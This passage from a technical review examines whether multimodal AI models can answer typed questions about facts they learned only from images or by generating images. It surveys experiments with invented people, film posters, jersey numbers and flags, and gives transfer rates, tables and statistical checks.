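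The preferred design, with shared attention and separate feed-forward layers, complicates the flag example. Information can pass between images and text through the shared attention, but each has its own feed-forward layers, which are thought to store most facts. The same researchers also tested removing particular concepts from either image understanding or image generation.

Many recent models learn during training how to divide their feed-forward layers. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. *Beyond Language Modeling* examined a model with 13.5 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, 16 of which process each token. After training it on a trillion tokens of mixed data, the researchers ran held-out text and images through it and labelled each expert by the kind of token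 it mostly received.

Most experts specialised in one kind of data, although part of the training loss encouraged the model to use all experts evenly. Text experts were the most common overall and dominated the early layers. Later layers had more image experts and more experts that served both text and images. The model also used largely the same experts to understand and generate images, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer examined.

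If the model stored its knowledge of the heron in an image expert, a typed question could draw on that knowledge only if the router sent some of the question's tokens to that expert. This might be one reason some models can draw things they cannot describe. But the analysis shows only where tokens go, and nobody checked what the experts had stored. The experts that process both images and text are the natural place to look for a shared fact.

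### Early or late introduction of images

Adapter-based models are trained on images only after the language model has been trained. To test the effect of this delay, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* fixed the total training at a trillion tokens and varied how many came before the first image, from none to 800 billion. Lengthening the text-only phase improved text scores slightly at first, with little further gain after 600 billion tokens. Image generation and most kinds of visual question answering got steadily worse as the phase grew longer.

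Part of that decline is unsurprising, because models that started on images later also processed fewer visual tokens, from 500 billion for those that had images from the start down to 100 billion for those that waited longest. In a larger comparison, the researchers removed this difference by training two 13.5-billion-parameter models on two trillion tokens each, with the same number of visual tokens. One had images from the start, and the other received none until 60% of the way through. The early-image model scored higher on average on visual questions (41.4% against 40.7%) and on text benchmarks (52.9% against 51.8%). These differences are small, though, and the late-image model did slightly better on questions about text and charts in pictures and on one image-generation benchmark.

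The researchers call the underlying effect "vision laziness". They took models trained on zero to 800 billion text tokens and gave each a new, randomly initialised feed-forward branch for images. Each model then trained on another 200 billion tokens, half text and half visual. The longer the text-only phase, the smaller the image branch's outputs were, both during training and afterwards. The vectors for the markers around each image were also smaller, and image tokens received less attention. The pattern was the same whether the visual half was captioning or image generation.

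All four measurements describe how a model processes an image, and a smaller output doesn't necessarily contain less knowledge. But a model that can predict most of a caption from language alone has less to learn from the photograph. Late training on images may therefore be a weak way to teach a language model new facts, even when all its weights can change. A direct test would train models on the same photographs of invented facts, either early or late, and compare their answers to typed questions about those facts.

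Leading developers use both approaches. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* lists Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemini as models that integrate images from the beginning, and Qwen3-VL as one built by joining an encoder to an already trained language model. Venhoff and colleagues also class GPT-4o as native. Both lists predate the newest closed models, and calling a model native doesn't specify which layers text and images share or whether training includes a loss on the images.

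### Where models look up facts about pictured things

In an adapter-based model, image and text tokens usually pass through the same feed-forward layers. The model may therefore be able to use knowledge learned from images to answer a text question, but different parts of those layers may still respond to images and to text. Several studies have looked inside models to test this. Most of them use facts that the language model probably learned from text, such as the country of a famous glacier, and compare how the model processes a prompt that names the subject with how it processes one that shows a picture.

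Models generally recall facts about a subject less well from a picture than from its name. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found that models recalled about half as many facts when they had to rely on an image. Venhoff and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,000 questions each, and counted only questions where the model had correctly identified what the picture showed. Eleven models did worse with the picture than their language model did with the name. Accuracy fell from 44% to 28% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 77% to 73% for GPT-4o, while the two Gemma 3 models showed no drop.

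To find the cause, Venhoff and colleagues added random noise to the tokens that identified the subject, either its name or its picture. They used gradients to estimate how much each layer contributed to the change in the answer. With names, the language models relied on early layers at the name's position and on middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. With pictures, three LLaVA-style models used only the later layers. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both the early and later layers for names and pictures.

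Their explanation is that LLaVA-style models recognise the subject too late, after the computation has passed the early layers that would look up facts about it, such as the glacier's country. In support of this, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors could identify the pictured object at every layer of Gemma and Qwen, but only from the middle-to-late layers of the LLaVA-style models. *Line of Sight* (2025) likewise found that the internal vectors of LLaVA-Next become more multimodal in later layers.

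In a second experiment, Venhoff and colleagues tested the explanation on questions that the original language model had answered correctly and the LLaVA-style model had not. They recorded the outputs of the language model's early feed-forward layers as it processed the name, then copied them into the LLaVA-style model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average. Copying them to random positions corrected 16%, so the early layers matter, but nearly half of the improvement did not depend on the position.

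Qwen2.5-VL doesn't fit a simple ranking of designs. It is adapter-based, yet the 7-billion-parameter version lost only two percentage points with pictures, and the largest version did slightly better with pictures than its language model did with names. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that its very long multimodal training, on more than four trillion tokens, compensated for starting that training late.

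Writing out intermediate reasoning also helps, because the model can name the subject and then look up the fact as it would for a typed question. This raised Pixtral-Large's score from 56% to 71%, almost matching its language model's 72%. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied four recent models that reason before answering. It attributed 76% of the errors to misidentifying the pictured subject, and naming the subject corrected 85% of those errors. However, *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) found that other models sometimes failed even after recognising the subject.

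These models turn a picture into a name and then use facts stored under that name. This does not help in the same way with the typed question about Ostrel's flag, which already contains the name. Answering it requires a fact that the model may have stored only in connection with the picture.

Determining whether text and image prompts use the same stored information requires a finer measurement. Nikankin and colleagues looked for circuits, the smallest sets of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that can perform a task. They compared the circuits for text and image versions of five tasks, including factual recall, in Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Gemma 3. On average, the two versions shared only 18% of their components. Overlap was close to zero where the models processed the picture or its text equivalent, 12% where they processed the question and 38% where they produced the answer.

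When Nikankin and colleagues swapped the parts that process the question or produce the answer between the image and text circuits, the models performed about as well as before. Swapping the parts that process the picture or its text equivalent reduced performance much more. So the models process the two kinds of input differently at first, then use different components with similar functions.

The result for Gemma 3 seems to conflict with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that names and pictures activate the same parts of that model. But they measured whole layers, while Nikankin and colleagues measured individual heads and neurons. A name and a picture can depend on the same layer and still use mostly different neurons within it. This evidence suggests that native training brings the routes for names and pictures closer together but does not merge them.

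Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, come closest to addressing the flag question, because they changed facts and then tested them with typed questions. They first ranked feed-forward neurons by how strongly each one promoted the correct answer. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, the overlap between the top 1,000 neurons for typed names and those for pictures was 0.022 in InstructBLIP, an older adapter-based model, and about 0.3 in Qwen-VL. When a prompt contained both the picture and the name, InstructBLIP used almost the same neurons as for the picture alone.

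The researchers then tested several ways of editing a fact in a finished model. One existing method, FiNE, changes a few selected neurons. The table shows how often the edited models gave the new answer.

| Model | Question with picture and name | Typed question only |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 86% | 68% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 97% | 93% |
| Qwen-VL | 92% | 80% |

Most of the edits carried over, which is more than the tiny neuron overlap in InstructBLIP would suggest. Editing the neurons for typed names and for pictures separately raised the typed scores to between 93% and 96%. Ordinary fine-tuning scored at least 98% on both kinds of question, but it also severely changed the models' answers to unrelated questions. Its high scores may therefore be partly due to the models giving the new answers indiscriminately.

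Fu and colleagues conclude that models keep knowledge about the same subject in separate pathways for text and images. However, their edits replaced facts that the models could already state, so when an edit failed, the model could still retrieve its old answer to a typed question. If a model learns about an invented flag only from pictures, it has no old answer to retrieve, so a typed question tests whether it can use what it learned from the pictures.

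## Teaching invented people through photographs and testing with descriptions

Wen and colleagues invented 100 people so that a model would have no prior knowledge of them. They taught the model these people's names using photographs in some runs and written descriptions in others, then tested every resulting model with both. If a model that learned a person only from photographs can name that person from a written description, it must be able to use some of what it learned from images in text.

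### The invented people and the training

Each person began as a random combination of attributes: one of eight ethnic or national identities, a gender, an age range, clothing, clothing colour, an accessory, hairstyle, hair colour, facial expression and background. The lists allow about 68 million combinations. For example, a profile might describe a laughing man with glasses, long red hair and a pink shirt, standing in front of mountains. The image generator Imagen 3 made photorealistic portraits from these profiles, and Gemini 2.0 wrote descriptions in the tone of someone describing a friend. Each person had 100 portraits and 100 descriptions for training, and the researchers kept one more of each for testing.

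The training prompt showed a portrait and asked "Based on the image, what is the person's name?", or gave a description and asked the same about that. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4b with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the correction can act along at most $r$ directions. Wen and colleagues set both $r$ and $\alpha$ to 32.

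When the model was trained on a single portrait of each person, its accuracy fell after about 25 passes because it was overfitting to those pictures. Using a new portrait in each pass solved this, and the model then named people almost perfectly from portraits it hadn't been trained on.

### Calculating the transfer rate

The transfer rate is accuracy in the target modality divided by accuracy in the source modality for the same facts. The most exact figures come from runs in which the models also learned a "favourite number" for each person. In one of these, all the training used photographs. The model named 100% of people from new photographs and 62% from descriptions, so its transfer rate was

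$$\frac{0.62}{1.00} = 62\%$$

The matching run trained on descriptions alone scored 100% on new descriptions and 35% on photographs, a rate of 35%. Runs with other kinds of favourite-number training gave rates of 64–68% from images to text and 36% from text to images. Each score is based on 100 questions, one per person, so its standard error is at most five percentage points, much smaller than the gap between the two directions.

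Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, use a stricter formula:

$$\text{TransferRate} = \frac{A_{\text{cross}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{direct}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{cross}}$ is accuracy in the target after training only in the source, $A_{\text{direct}}$ is accuracy in the target after training there directly, and $A_{\text{base}}$ is the untrained model's accuracy. Training directly on descriptions gave an $A_{\text{direct}}$ of 100%, and $A_{\text{base}}$ should be about 0 because the names are invented, so the image-to-text rate is again about 62%.

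A baseline of zero is too low here because Wen and colleagues chose names to suit each person's identity and gender, and the descriptions mention both. A model that had learned the list of 100 names but nothing about anyone's appearance could still match a description of a Korean woman to a Korean woman's name. With eight identities and two genders there are 16 groups, so guessing within the right group would be correct about 16 times in 100. Using 0.16 as the baseline lowers the image-to-text rate to (0.62 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or 55%, and the text-to-image rate to 23%. Both rates still show transfer, and the correction is probably a little too large, since American and British names are hard to tell apart.

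The asymmetry may arise because a portrait shows nearly everything its description mentions, while a description leaves out most of a face. This can't fully explain it, because transfer from text to images can fail even when no information is missing. In *Multimodal View Training*, Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-Omni, a model that takes in text, speech and images, to give new answers to factual questions. Averaged over four text-based training methods, the model gave the new answer 96.0% of the time when the question was typed and 7.4% when the same words were shown as an image of printed text. The new answers replaced ones the model had already learned, so it may have reverted to the old ones when the question was an image.

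### More photographs, larger models and captions

Wen and colleagues plotted target accuracy against source accuracy during training. Varied portraits and descriptions raised both, but the slope of the line stayed about the same. The 12-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 were also more accurate than the 4-billion one in both modalities, again with little change in the slope. The larger models therefore learned more of the facts but did not transfer a noticeably larger share of them to the other modality.

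Accuracy on descriptions kept rising as the model trained on more portraits, even after accuracy on photographs had levelled off near 100%. The transfer rate must therefore have been rising at that stage, a trend the slope does not capture. A developer who stopped testing once the model could recognise everyone in photographs would have missed its continued improvement on text.

A theory from Kulshreshtha and colleagues suggests why extra photographs might help only up to a point. They treat each training example as moving the weights along two directions: a content direction, shared by every presentation of the same fact, and a surface direction, tied to the particular wording or modality. Let the content direction have length 1, and let the matrix $G$ hold the inner products of the surface directions. For a test input that shares the content but none of the surface cues, the gain in the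 log probability of the right answer, as a share of the gain in training, is

$$\frac{\Pi}{1+\Pi}, \qquad \Pi = \mathbf{1}^{\top} G^{-1} \mathbf{1}$$

Suppose the surface directions of $k$ photographs of one person have a common part with squared length $c^2$, because they are all photographs, and separate parts with squared length $d^2$ each. Then $\Pi = k/(d^2 + kc^2)$. If $c^2$ and $d^2$ are both 0.5, one photograph gives a share of 50% and 100 photographs give 66%. The common part keeps the share from exceeding 67%, however many photographs there are.

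The values are invented, and the theory assumes that training changes the weights only slightly. Kulshreshtha and colleagues developed it for reworded questions, and nobody has tested it on the portraits. They checked that content directions exist by comparing weight changes, which had an average similarity of 0.24 for a question and its reworded version, against 0.01 for questions about different facts. Training on typed, spoken and printed versions of each question together raised accuracy on the new answers above 99% in all three formats. But this remedy puts the fact into text, so the result provides little evidence about facts that remain only in pictures.

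Wen and colleagues tried a different remedy, adding examples in which the model had to describe an image. Captioned portraits from the same synthetic collection, held out from the naming task, clearly improved transfer, but captioned everyday photographs from the COCO dataset did not. The model evidently needed practice with the kind of picture and description used in the test. For Ostrel's flag, the equivalent might be captioned photographs of other towns' flags. Telling the model at test time to recall what it had learned from the other modality made no significant difference.

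### Questions that take two steps

The researchers used the favourite numbers to test whether a model could combine two facts. They trained it to name a person from a photograph and to give the number that goes with each typed name, then tested whether it could give the number for a photograph or description. The table shows four of the six training combinations.

| Names learned from | Numbers learned from | Number, given a description | Number, given a photograph | Number, given the typed name |
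|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Typed names | 27% | 65% | 99% |
| Descriptions | Typed names | 11% | 5% | 99% |
| Photographs | Photographs | 50% | 100% | 7% |
| Descriptions | Descriptions | 100% | 31% | 8% |

In the top row, the model named 64% of people from a description and gave the correct number for 99% of typed names. If it had chained the two steps perfectly, it would have given the correct number for about 63% of descriptions, but it did so for 27%. For photographs, it gave the correct number 65% of the time, compared with the 99% expected from perfect chaining. The model that had learned names from descriptions gave the correct number for only 11% of descriptions, although it made almost no errors on either step alone.

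These models had to answer directly, so the figures may understate what current reasoning models could retrieve. Written reasoning helped most of the models that Venhoff and colleagues tested, and it might let a model state the name before recalling the number.

The 7% in the third row is the result most relevant to the flag. That model had learned each person's name and number from photographs, and could give either one when shown a new portrait. But when given the name and asked for the number, it almost always failed. It had learned to produce the name and the number from the face, but had not learned to produce anything from the name.

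In the fourth row, a model taught the same facts through descriptions scored 8%, practically the same, so images are not the main cause. The pattern matches the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on 100 pairs of names in one direction left accuracy in reverse at zero. Accuracy rose to nearly 50% when the training also included questions whose answer was the person they named, such as who the wife of Alice's husband is. So the direction in which a model learns a fact can matter more than whether it learns it from pictures or words.

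### A number printed on the photograph

In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues printed each person's favourite number on the training photographs and trained the model only to give the person's name. This is closer to the case of the background flag, because neither the number nor any question about it appeared in the training text.

The researchers looked for traces of the number in the weights by printing either the right number or another person's number on a test portrait and comparing the model's loss on the name. They scored how well the loss separated the two cases, with 0.5 being guessing and 1 being perfect. The score rose from near 0.5 to about 0.7 after 100 passes through the data, but when they tried to get the model to state the numbers, the success rate was close to zero.

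Wen and colleagues call this unintentional memorisation because the number has nothing to do with the task. But a number that belongs to one person is a clue to that person's name, just as a heron on green is a clue to "Ostrel", so learning it could help the model during training. The model became sensitive to the number but could not report it.

### How close the naming test comes to the flag question

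The naming test is easier than the flag question because it runs in the same direction as the training, from appearance to name. The description includes the pink shirt, whereas a model given a typed name and asked "What colour is this person's shirt?" would have to supply that detail itself. The 62% result therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model could describe Ostrel's flag.

Recognition may not depend much on faces either. Each profile includes clothes, expression and background as well as lasting features. Identity, gender and age alone divide the 100 people into 48 possible groups of about two each, so shirt colour would often be enough to tell the people in a group apart.

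The test is demanding in one respect, because the model must write the name without a list of options. Qiu and colleagues found that one of their models, which had learned invented objects by drawing them, chose the right name from four options 60% of the time. Without options in the prompt, it identified the name 14% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing.

Going from a name to a visual detail is the harder test, and researchers have mostly applied it to models taught through image generation. Li and colleagues found partial transfer in such models, while Aerni and colleagues found descriptions barely better than guesses. *Gate-and-Merge* (2026) instead studies personalisation, which teaches a model about a user's own people or objects, and includes text-only questions such as the colour of a person's hair. Its method scored 66.4% on questions about one person or object and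 52.1% on questions about several, compared with 61.5% and 47.3% for an earlier method, Yo'LLaVA. These scores are evidence of transfer from images only if the training text never stated such details.

Fine-tuning on 100 people is also far more concentrated than pretraining, so the transfer rates may be higher than pretraining would produce. But a large pretraining collection contains many captions of similar pictures, and that kind of data improved transfer for the portraits. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

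### New facts and new words in 2026

*MMKU-Bench* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to more than 25,000 facts about real subjects. For some, the researchers changed the answers to facts the models already knew. Others were about subjects that first appeared in Wikipedia between February and November 2025. The training questions came with a picture and referred to "this game", for example, while the text-only test questions named the game.

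For the changed facts, accuracy was substantially lower on typed questions than on picture questions. The gap was smaller for the new facts, but this is weak evidence of good transfer because the models had learned few of them. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on picture questions about new facts only from about 5% to 17–18%. The answers also appeared as text during training, so the pictures identified the subject but did not contain the fact.

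Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught two small Qwen3-VL models a pair of invented nouns, one for a single imaginary creature and one for several. The captions were identical except for the new word, as in "Look at the [wug]" and "Look at the [wugs]". The models received each word as a single token, so the final "s" was not available as a clue, and only the pictures showed which word was plural.

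The researchers then removed the pictures and tested whether the models chose correctly between "jump" and "jumps" after each new word. Both models did better than chance on 2,800 pairs of sentences, even with up to three other nouns between the subject and the verb. They did worse than with familiar nouns. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the vectors for the new words had moved towards those of known singular and plural nouns. They moved further after training on pictures than after training on sentences that showed whether the new words were singular or plural.

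Like the flag question, this text-only test starts from the word and depends on something the model learned from pictures. The training method probably made it easier. Studdiford and Misra froze everything in the model except the vectors for the two new words, and both models use the same vector to read a word and to write it. Learning to write "[wugs]" beneath a picture of several creatures therefore also changed the vector the model used when it later read "[wugs]". Singular or plural is also a two-way distinction that the models already made for thousands of nouns, whereas Ostrel's flag could have had almost anything on it.

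## Teaching invented facts through image generation

The portrait experiments mostly trained models to go from appearance to name, so it is hard to tell whether the models failed because of that direction or because they learned from pictures. Training a model to draw a subject from its name removes this difficulty. It also lets researchers check whether the model has learned a fact, because they can ask it for a drawing as well as a sentence.

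### Film posters

Aerni and colleagues use the term modal aphasia for a model's failure to describe in words something it can draw accurately. In August 2025, they asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory, and to describe the same posters in separate conversations without web search. Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, drafted a checklist for each poster and graded the drawings and descriptions, and the researchers corrected its work by hand. On average, the drawings failed about 6% of the checklist items and the descriptions failed about 45%.

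For the second Harry Potter film, the description had Harry holding a wand instead of the sword shown on the poster. It also included Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which appears on the poster. In the drawing, 16 of the 17 items were correct.

The checklists make the gap between descriptions and drawings look somewhat larger than it is. Some items, such as "Snape is not present", were included only because an earlier grading round had caught that mistake, nearly always in a description. In the one grading run with full counts, the descriptions failed 20 of 21 such items and the drawings failed none. Of the other 122 items, the descriptions still failed 43 (35%) and the drawings failed 6 (5%).

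Famous posters are a poor substitute for Ostrel's flag because people have written a great deal about these films. ChatGPT-5 may have put Dumbledore on the poster because text about Harry Potter mentions him so often. OpenAI also hasn't published how ChatGPT-5 makes images. If ChatGPT-5 passes the request to a separate network, the experiment compares the memories of two different models. Aerni and colleagues argue that text and images probably share a representation, since ChatGPT-5 can edit a picture accurately over several messages, but they needed open models to test this properly.

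### Invented faces and a shared backbone

For this test, the researchers invented 600 people, one for every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five options for accessories. Each person had one synthetic portrait and a random name. They fine-tuned two unified models, Janus-Pro (7 billion parameters) and Harmon (1.5 billion), to draw the right portrait from the name alone. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions in text about each person's eyes, hair and accessories.

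The models got these details right about three times as often in drawings as in written answers, which were barely more accurate than the 20% expected from guessing. With 2,400 questions after each training run, that accuracy should vary by only about one percentage point by chance. The test also favoured written answers over drawings, because the questions listed the options and the researchers discarded unintelligible answers instead of counting them as wrong.

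Fine-tuning changed only the backbone, the language model at the centre of each system, and left the image encoder and decoder frozen. The model could not draw "Halsey Welson", one of the invented people, before training, but could afterwards. Whatever connects that name to a particular face must therefore lie in the change to the backbone's weights. Typed questions pass through the same weights, so the models' failure to answer them can't be explained by a frozen language model, as it could be for some adapter-based models.

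But the backbone could use some neurons mainly when it is producing an image. Nikankin and colleagues found a similar separation in models that use mostly different components for text and image versions of the same task. Training only the backbone rules out storage in a separate image module, but it does not show that a typed question activates the neurons that hold the face.

After fine-tuning, Janus-Pro's score on tinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, rose from 44.9% to 46.7%, and Harmon's rose from 43.0% to 45.7%, so fine-tuning had not simply damaged the models' ability to answer questions. Aerni and colleagues also gave Harmon the same multiple-choice questions but replaced the person's name with a description, partly in German. Harmon did clearly better than chance but still scored poorly for such an easy task.

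A second experiment tested whether the models had only memorised whole pictures. Aerni and colleagues made up words for colours, patterns, positions and shapes, so that "leamasifer" meant a triangle, and trained the models to draw combinations of them. Both models could also draw combinations they had never practised, which they could not have done by memorising pictures. Janus-Pro put shapes in the right position in about 97% of its drawings, but when asked what the position words meant, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. It beat guessing on the shape words, at about 23% against 14%, but with only seven shapes and three training runs, that difference amounts to about two answers.

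### Seven kinds of invented fact

The models in the face experiment did not practice answering questions during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues corrected this in Knowledge Transfer Probing, their test of whether models can state in text the facts they learned through image generation. Alongside the image training, they gave each model 10,000 text questions on unrelated subjects to familiarize it with the format.

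The dataset contains 50 invented subjects for each of seven kinds of fact, 350 in all, and about 25 pictures of each subject. The captions name the subject and often describe the scene in detail, but leave out the fact. Textual accessibility is the share of these facts that a model states correctly when asked a typed question. Visual accessibility is the share that it depicts correctly when asked for a picture.

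The three models tested were BAGEL, which has separate branches for understanding and generating images; SenseNova-U1, which works directly on pixels; and GLM-Omni, an in-house model at the Chinese company Z.AI. Each cell in the table below gives textual accessibility first and visual accessibility second, in per cent.

| Fact | Guessing | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a font | 16.7 | 14 / 20 | 16 / 70 | 20 / 32 |
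| Number of objects | 25 | 14 / 42 | 24 / 46 | 32 / 34 |
| Number on a jersey | 0 | 0 / 4 | 2 / 72 | 0 / 88 |
| Shape of a badge | 20 | 10 / 58 | 20 / 88 | 20 / 98 |
| Larger of two countries | 50 | 24 / 60 | 40 / 24 | 68 / 98 |
| Arrangement of stripes on a flag | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 62 | 0 / 0 |
| Title of a book | 0 | 0 / 36 | 0 / 16 | 0 / 78 |
| **Average** | **15.96** | **8.86 / 31.43** | **14.57 / 54.00** | **20.00 / 61.14** |

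SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of the jersey numbers correctly but gave none of them correctly when asked in text. It also drew nearly every badge correctly, but it answered questions about the badges' shapes with exactly chance accuracy.

Only SenseNova-U1 beat guessing on average, and a binomial calculation shows how little of that is solid. If a model guesses each of $n$ answers with probability $p$ of being right, the chance of at least $k$ correct answers is

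$$P(X \geq k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

SenseNova-U1 gave 34 correct answers out of 50 (68%) on the countries. With $p = 0.5$, the chance of doing at least that well by guessing is 0.8%. The corresponding chance is 16% for its 16 correct answers about numbers of objects and 32% for its 10 about colours. GLM-Omni's single correct jersey number means little, because a model that guesses a number from 0 to 99 for each of 50 jerseys has a 39% chance of getting at least one right.

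Only SenseNova-U1's 68% stands out, and it is weaker evidence than the 0.8% suggests. The table has 12 scores on questions with a short list of possible answers, and if every model were guessing, the chance of at least one score that good would be about 9%. BAGEL's 24% on the countries is further below 50% than SenseNova-U1's 68% is above it, so the models' answers clearly don't behave like coin tosses. On this evidence, image generation alone gave these models little or no ability to state the facts.

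The comparison between drawing and stating slightly favors drawing. Li and colleagues took the drawing prompts from the training captions, whereas the typed questions were new to the model. They also accepted small spelling mistakes in drawn book titles but not in typed ones. This leniency could explain part of the gap on titles, but not the gap on jersey numbers, which had to be exactly right in both tests.

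### Practice on other subjects

A model might have learned these facts by drawing them but lack practice in using them to answer in words. Li and colleagues tested this with a method they call textual alignment. They split the subjects of each kind into two halves and trained the models on pictures of every subject, adding text questions and answers for only one half. They then tested the models on the other half, whose facts had appeared only in pictures.

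In a second version, interleaved alignment, the model also trained on longer responses about the first half of the subjects. In each one, it reasoned briefly, generated a picture of the subject, described the picture and gave the answer. In the test, the model still answered typed questions directly in words.

| Model | No alignment | Textual alignment | Interleaved alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 8.86% | 15.43% | 17.14% |
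| GLM-Omni | 14.57% | 12.57% | 26.86% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 20.00% | 28.00% | 28.57% |

The first column covers all 350 subjects and the other two cover only the 175 in the second half, so part of any change from the first column could come from easier or harder questions. For some results, this can't explain the whole change. Without alignment, SenseNova-U1 got 10 of the 50 badge shapes right. Even if all 10 had been among the 25 badges tested later, it would have scored 40% on those, compared with 68% (17 of 25) after textual alignment. The chance of getting at least 17 right by guessing among five shapes is less than one in a million.

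This is the strongest evidence in the experiment that a model can learn a fact from images and state it in text. No text gave the shape of any of those 25 badges, and the questions gave the name and asked for the detail, like the question about Ostrel's flag. SenseNova-U1 also got all 25 countries right after textual alignment, but that gain is less certain because its 34 correct answers without alignment could already have included all 25.

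BAGEL's improvement is probably not transfer, because its average score rose only from well below the guessing rate to roughly that rate, and it did not score clearly above the rate on any kind of fact. Practice seems to have taught BAGEL what kind of answer to give without giving it access to the correct one.

The advantage of interleaved over textual alignment comes almost entirely from GLM-Omni, which gave 47 correct answers out of 175 with interleaved alignment and 22 with textual alignment. The difference was three answers for BAGEL and one for SenseNova-U1. GLM-Omni's score rose from 12% to 64% on badge shapes and from 0% to 40% on the stripes of invented flags. The flags are the closest match to the Ostrel case, and GLM-Omni is the only one of the three models that could draw them without alignment.

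Li and colleagues then repeated the interleaved training on GLM-Omni without computing a loss on the pictures inside the responses. The model still had those pictures as context and still trained on the surrounding text and the ordinary captioned pictures. Its average score fell from 26.86% to 13.71%, close to its score with textual alignment. The benefit therefore came from learning to produce the picture before the answer, not just from having it as context, even though the model produced no picture at test time.

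Neither kind of practice helped with jersey numbers or book titles when the model had to answer directly. All three models scored 0% on the untaught half for both, although with textual alignment they had learned to state 72% of the taught jersey numbers and 76–96% of the taught titles. The successes all came from questions with few possible answers or, for the flags, a fairly regular kind of answer, whereas a jersey can have any of 100 numbers and a book can have any title. Ostrel's flag is in between, since "heron" is a familiar word but a town might put hundreds of other things on its flag.

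### Whether the design of the model matters

The three models differ in too many ways, including how long they trained, for their scores to show which design transfers facts best. Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared designs more directly in *Transferability Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, though they studied general skills and not particular facts. They tested whether training a skill in image understanding also improves that skill in image generation, and the reverse. Models that use one transformer and one visual encoder for both tasks showed consistent transfer, while more loosely connected designs showed little or none.

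*Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs built from the same small language model. When images and text used the same layers, training on both image understanding and generation slightly improved understanding but made the generated images worse. Giving all images a separate branch improved generation but worsened understanding. The best compromise processed text and input images in the language model's layers and used a separate branch for the images being generated.

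That compromise could hurt performance on the flag question, because the model may store the heron in the drawing branch, which a typed question never activates. Wu, Diao and colleagues did find that drawing can help language in other ways. Training on geometric diagrams as well as geometry problems raised scores on both geometry and general mathematical reasoning. Their study measured this gain in skill but did not test whether the model could state a fact visible only in one diagram.

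### Drawing before answering

A model that can draw a jersey but can't state its number could draw the jersey first and then read the number from its own picture. The user supplies only a text question, so the fact still has to come from the model's weights. Li and colleagues tried this on the models with interleaved alignment, using the same 175 untaught subjects.

| Model | Answering directly | Drawing first |
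|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 17.14% | 20.57% |
| GLM-Omni | 26.86% | 41.14% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 28.57% | 34.86% |

The clearest change was in jersey numbers, where drawing raised the three models' scores from 0% to 4%, 36% and 20%, in the order of the table. In one example, SenseNova-U1 answered directly that Dulmark, an invented player, wore number 69. When it drew the jersey first, the picture showed 31, the correct number, and the model gave that answer. GLM-Omni's score on flag stripes rose from 40% to 64%.

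Even when the models drew a picture before answering, they recovered much less than they could draw. SenseNova-U1 had drawn 88% of jersey numbers correctly before alignment, but reached only 20% accuracy when it drew first and then answered. The drawing test used detailed captions from training, which may have helped the model retrieve the right picture, and a short question gives it less information. Models can also fail to read the picture. Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, found that current unified models often struggle to use a picture even when it is accurate.

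The method also needs a model that can generate an image partway through its answer. Aerni and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to visualise each poster before describing it, but the descriptions still contained far more errors than the drawings. That version could not generate images while reasoning, so the instruction changed only the wording of the request.

Models have similar difficulty transferring facts from text to pictures. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, edited unified models to say, for example, that apples are blue, then asked for a picture without mentioning the colour. With the most successful combination of model and editing method, the model began its typed answer correctly for 76% of the edits, but its pictures showed the new fact for only 18.5%. When the model first wrote out facts about the subject, picture accuracy rose for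 every combination tested, by up to 18.6 percentage points.

In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with invented characters. They taught models the characters' profiles in text, and most of the models could use the profiles to generate pictures only after reasoning in words. Whether a model learned a fact from words or pictures, it helps if the model first expresses the fact in that form. A model can evidently convert between words and pictures once it has produced one of them, but it has more trouble going straight from a stored fact to the other form.

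### A colour the model could draw but not name

*Modal Aphasia* and Li and colleagues' study both taught new facts to models that had already been trained. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* instead reports an experiment that left a concept out of one kind of training from the start. The researchers rendered about a million simple scenes containing one to seven coloured objects, and trained models to generate the scenes, caption them and answer questions about them. To test transfer from generation, they removed a concept such as "yellow" from all captions and questions but kept it in the generation data. The model could practise drawing yellow triangles on request, but never had to write that a triangle was yellow.

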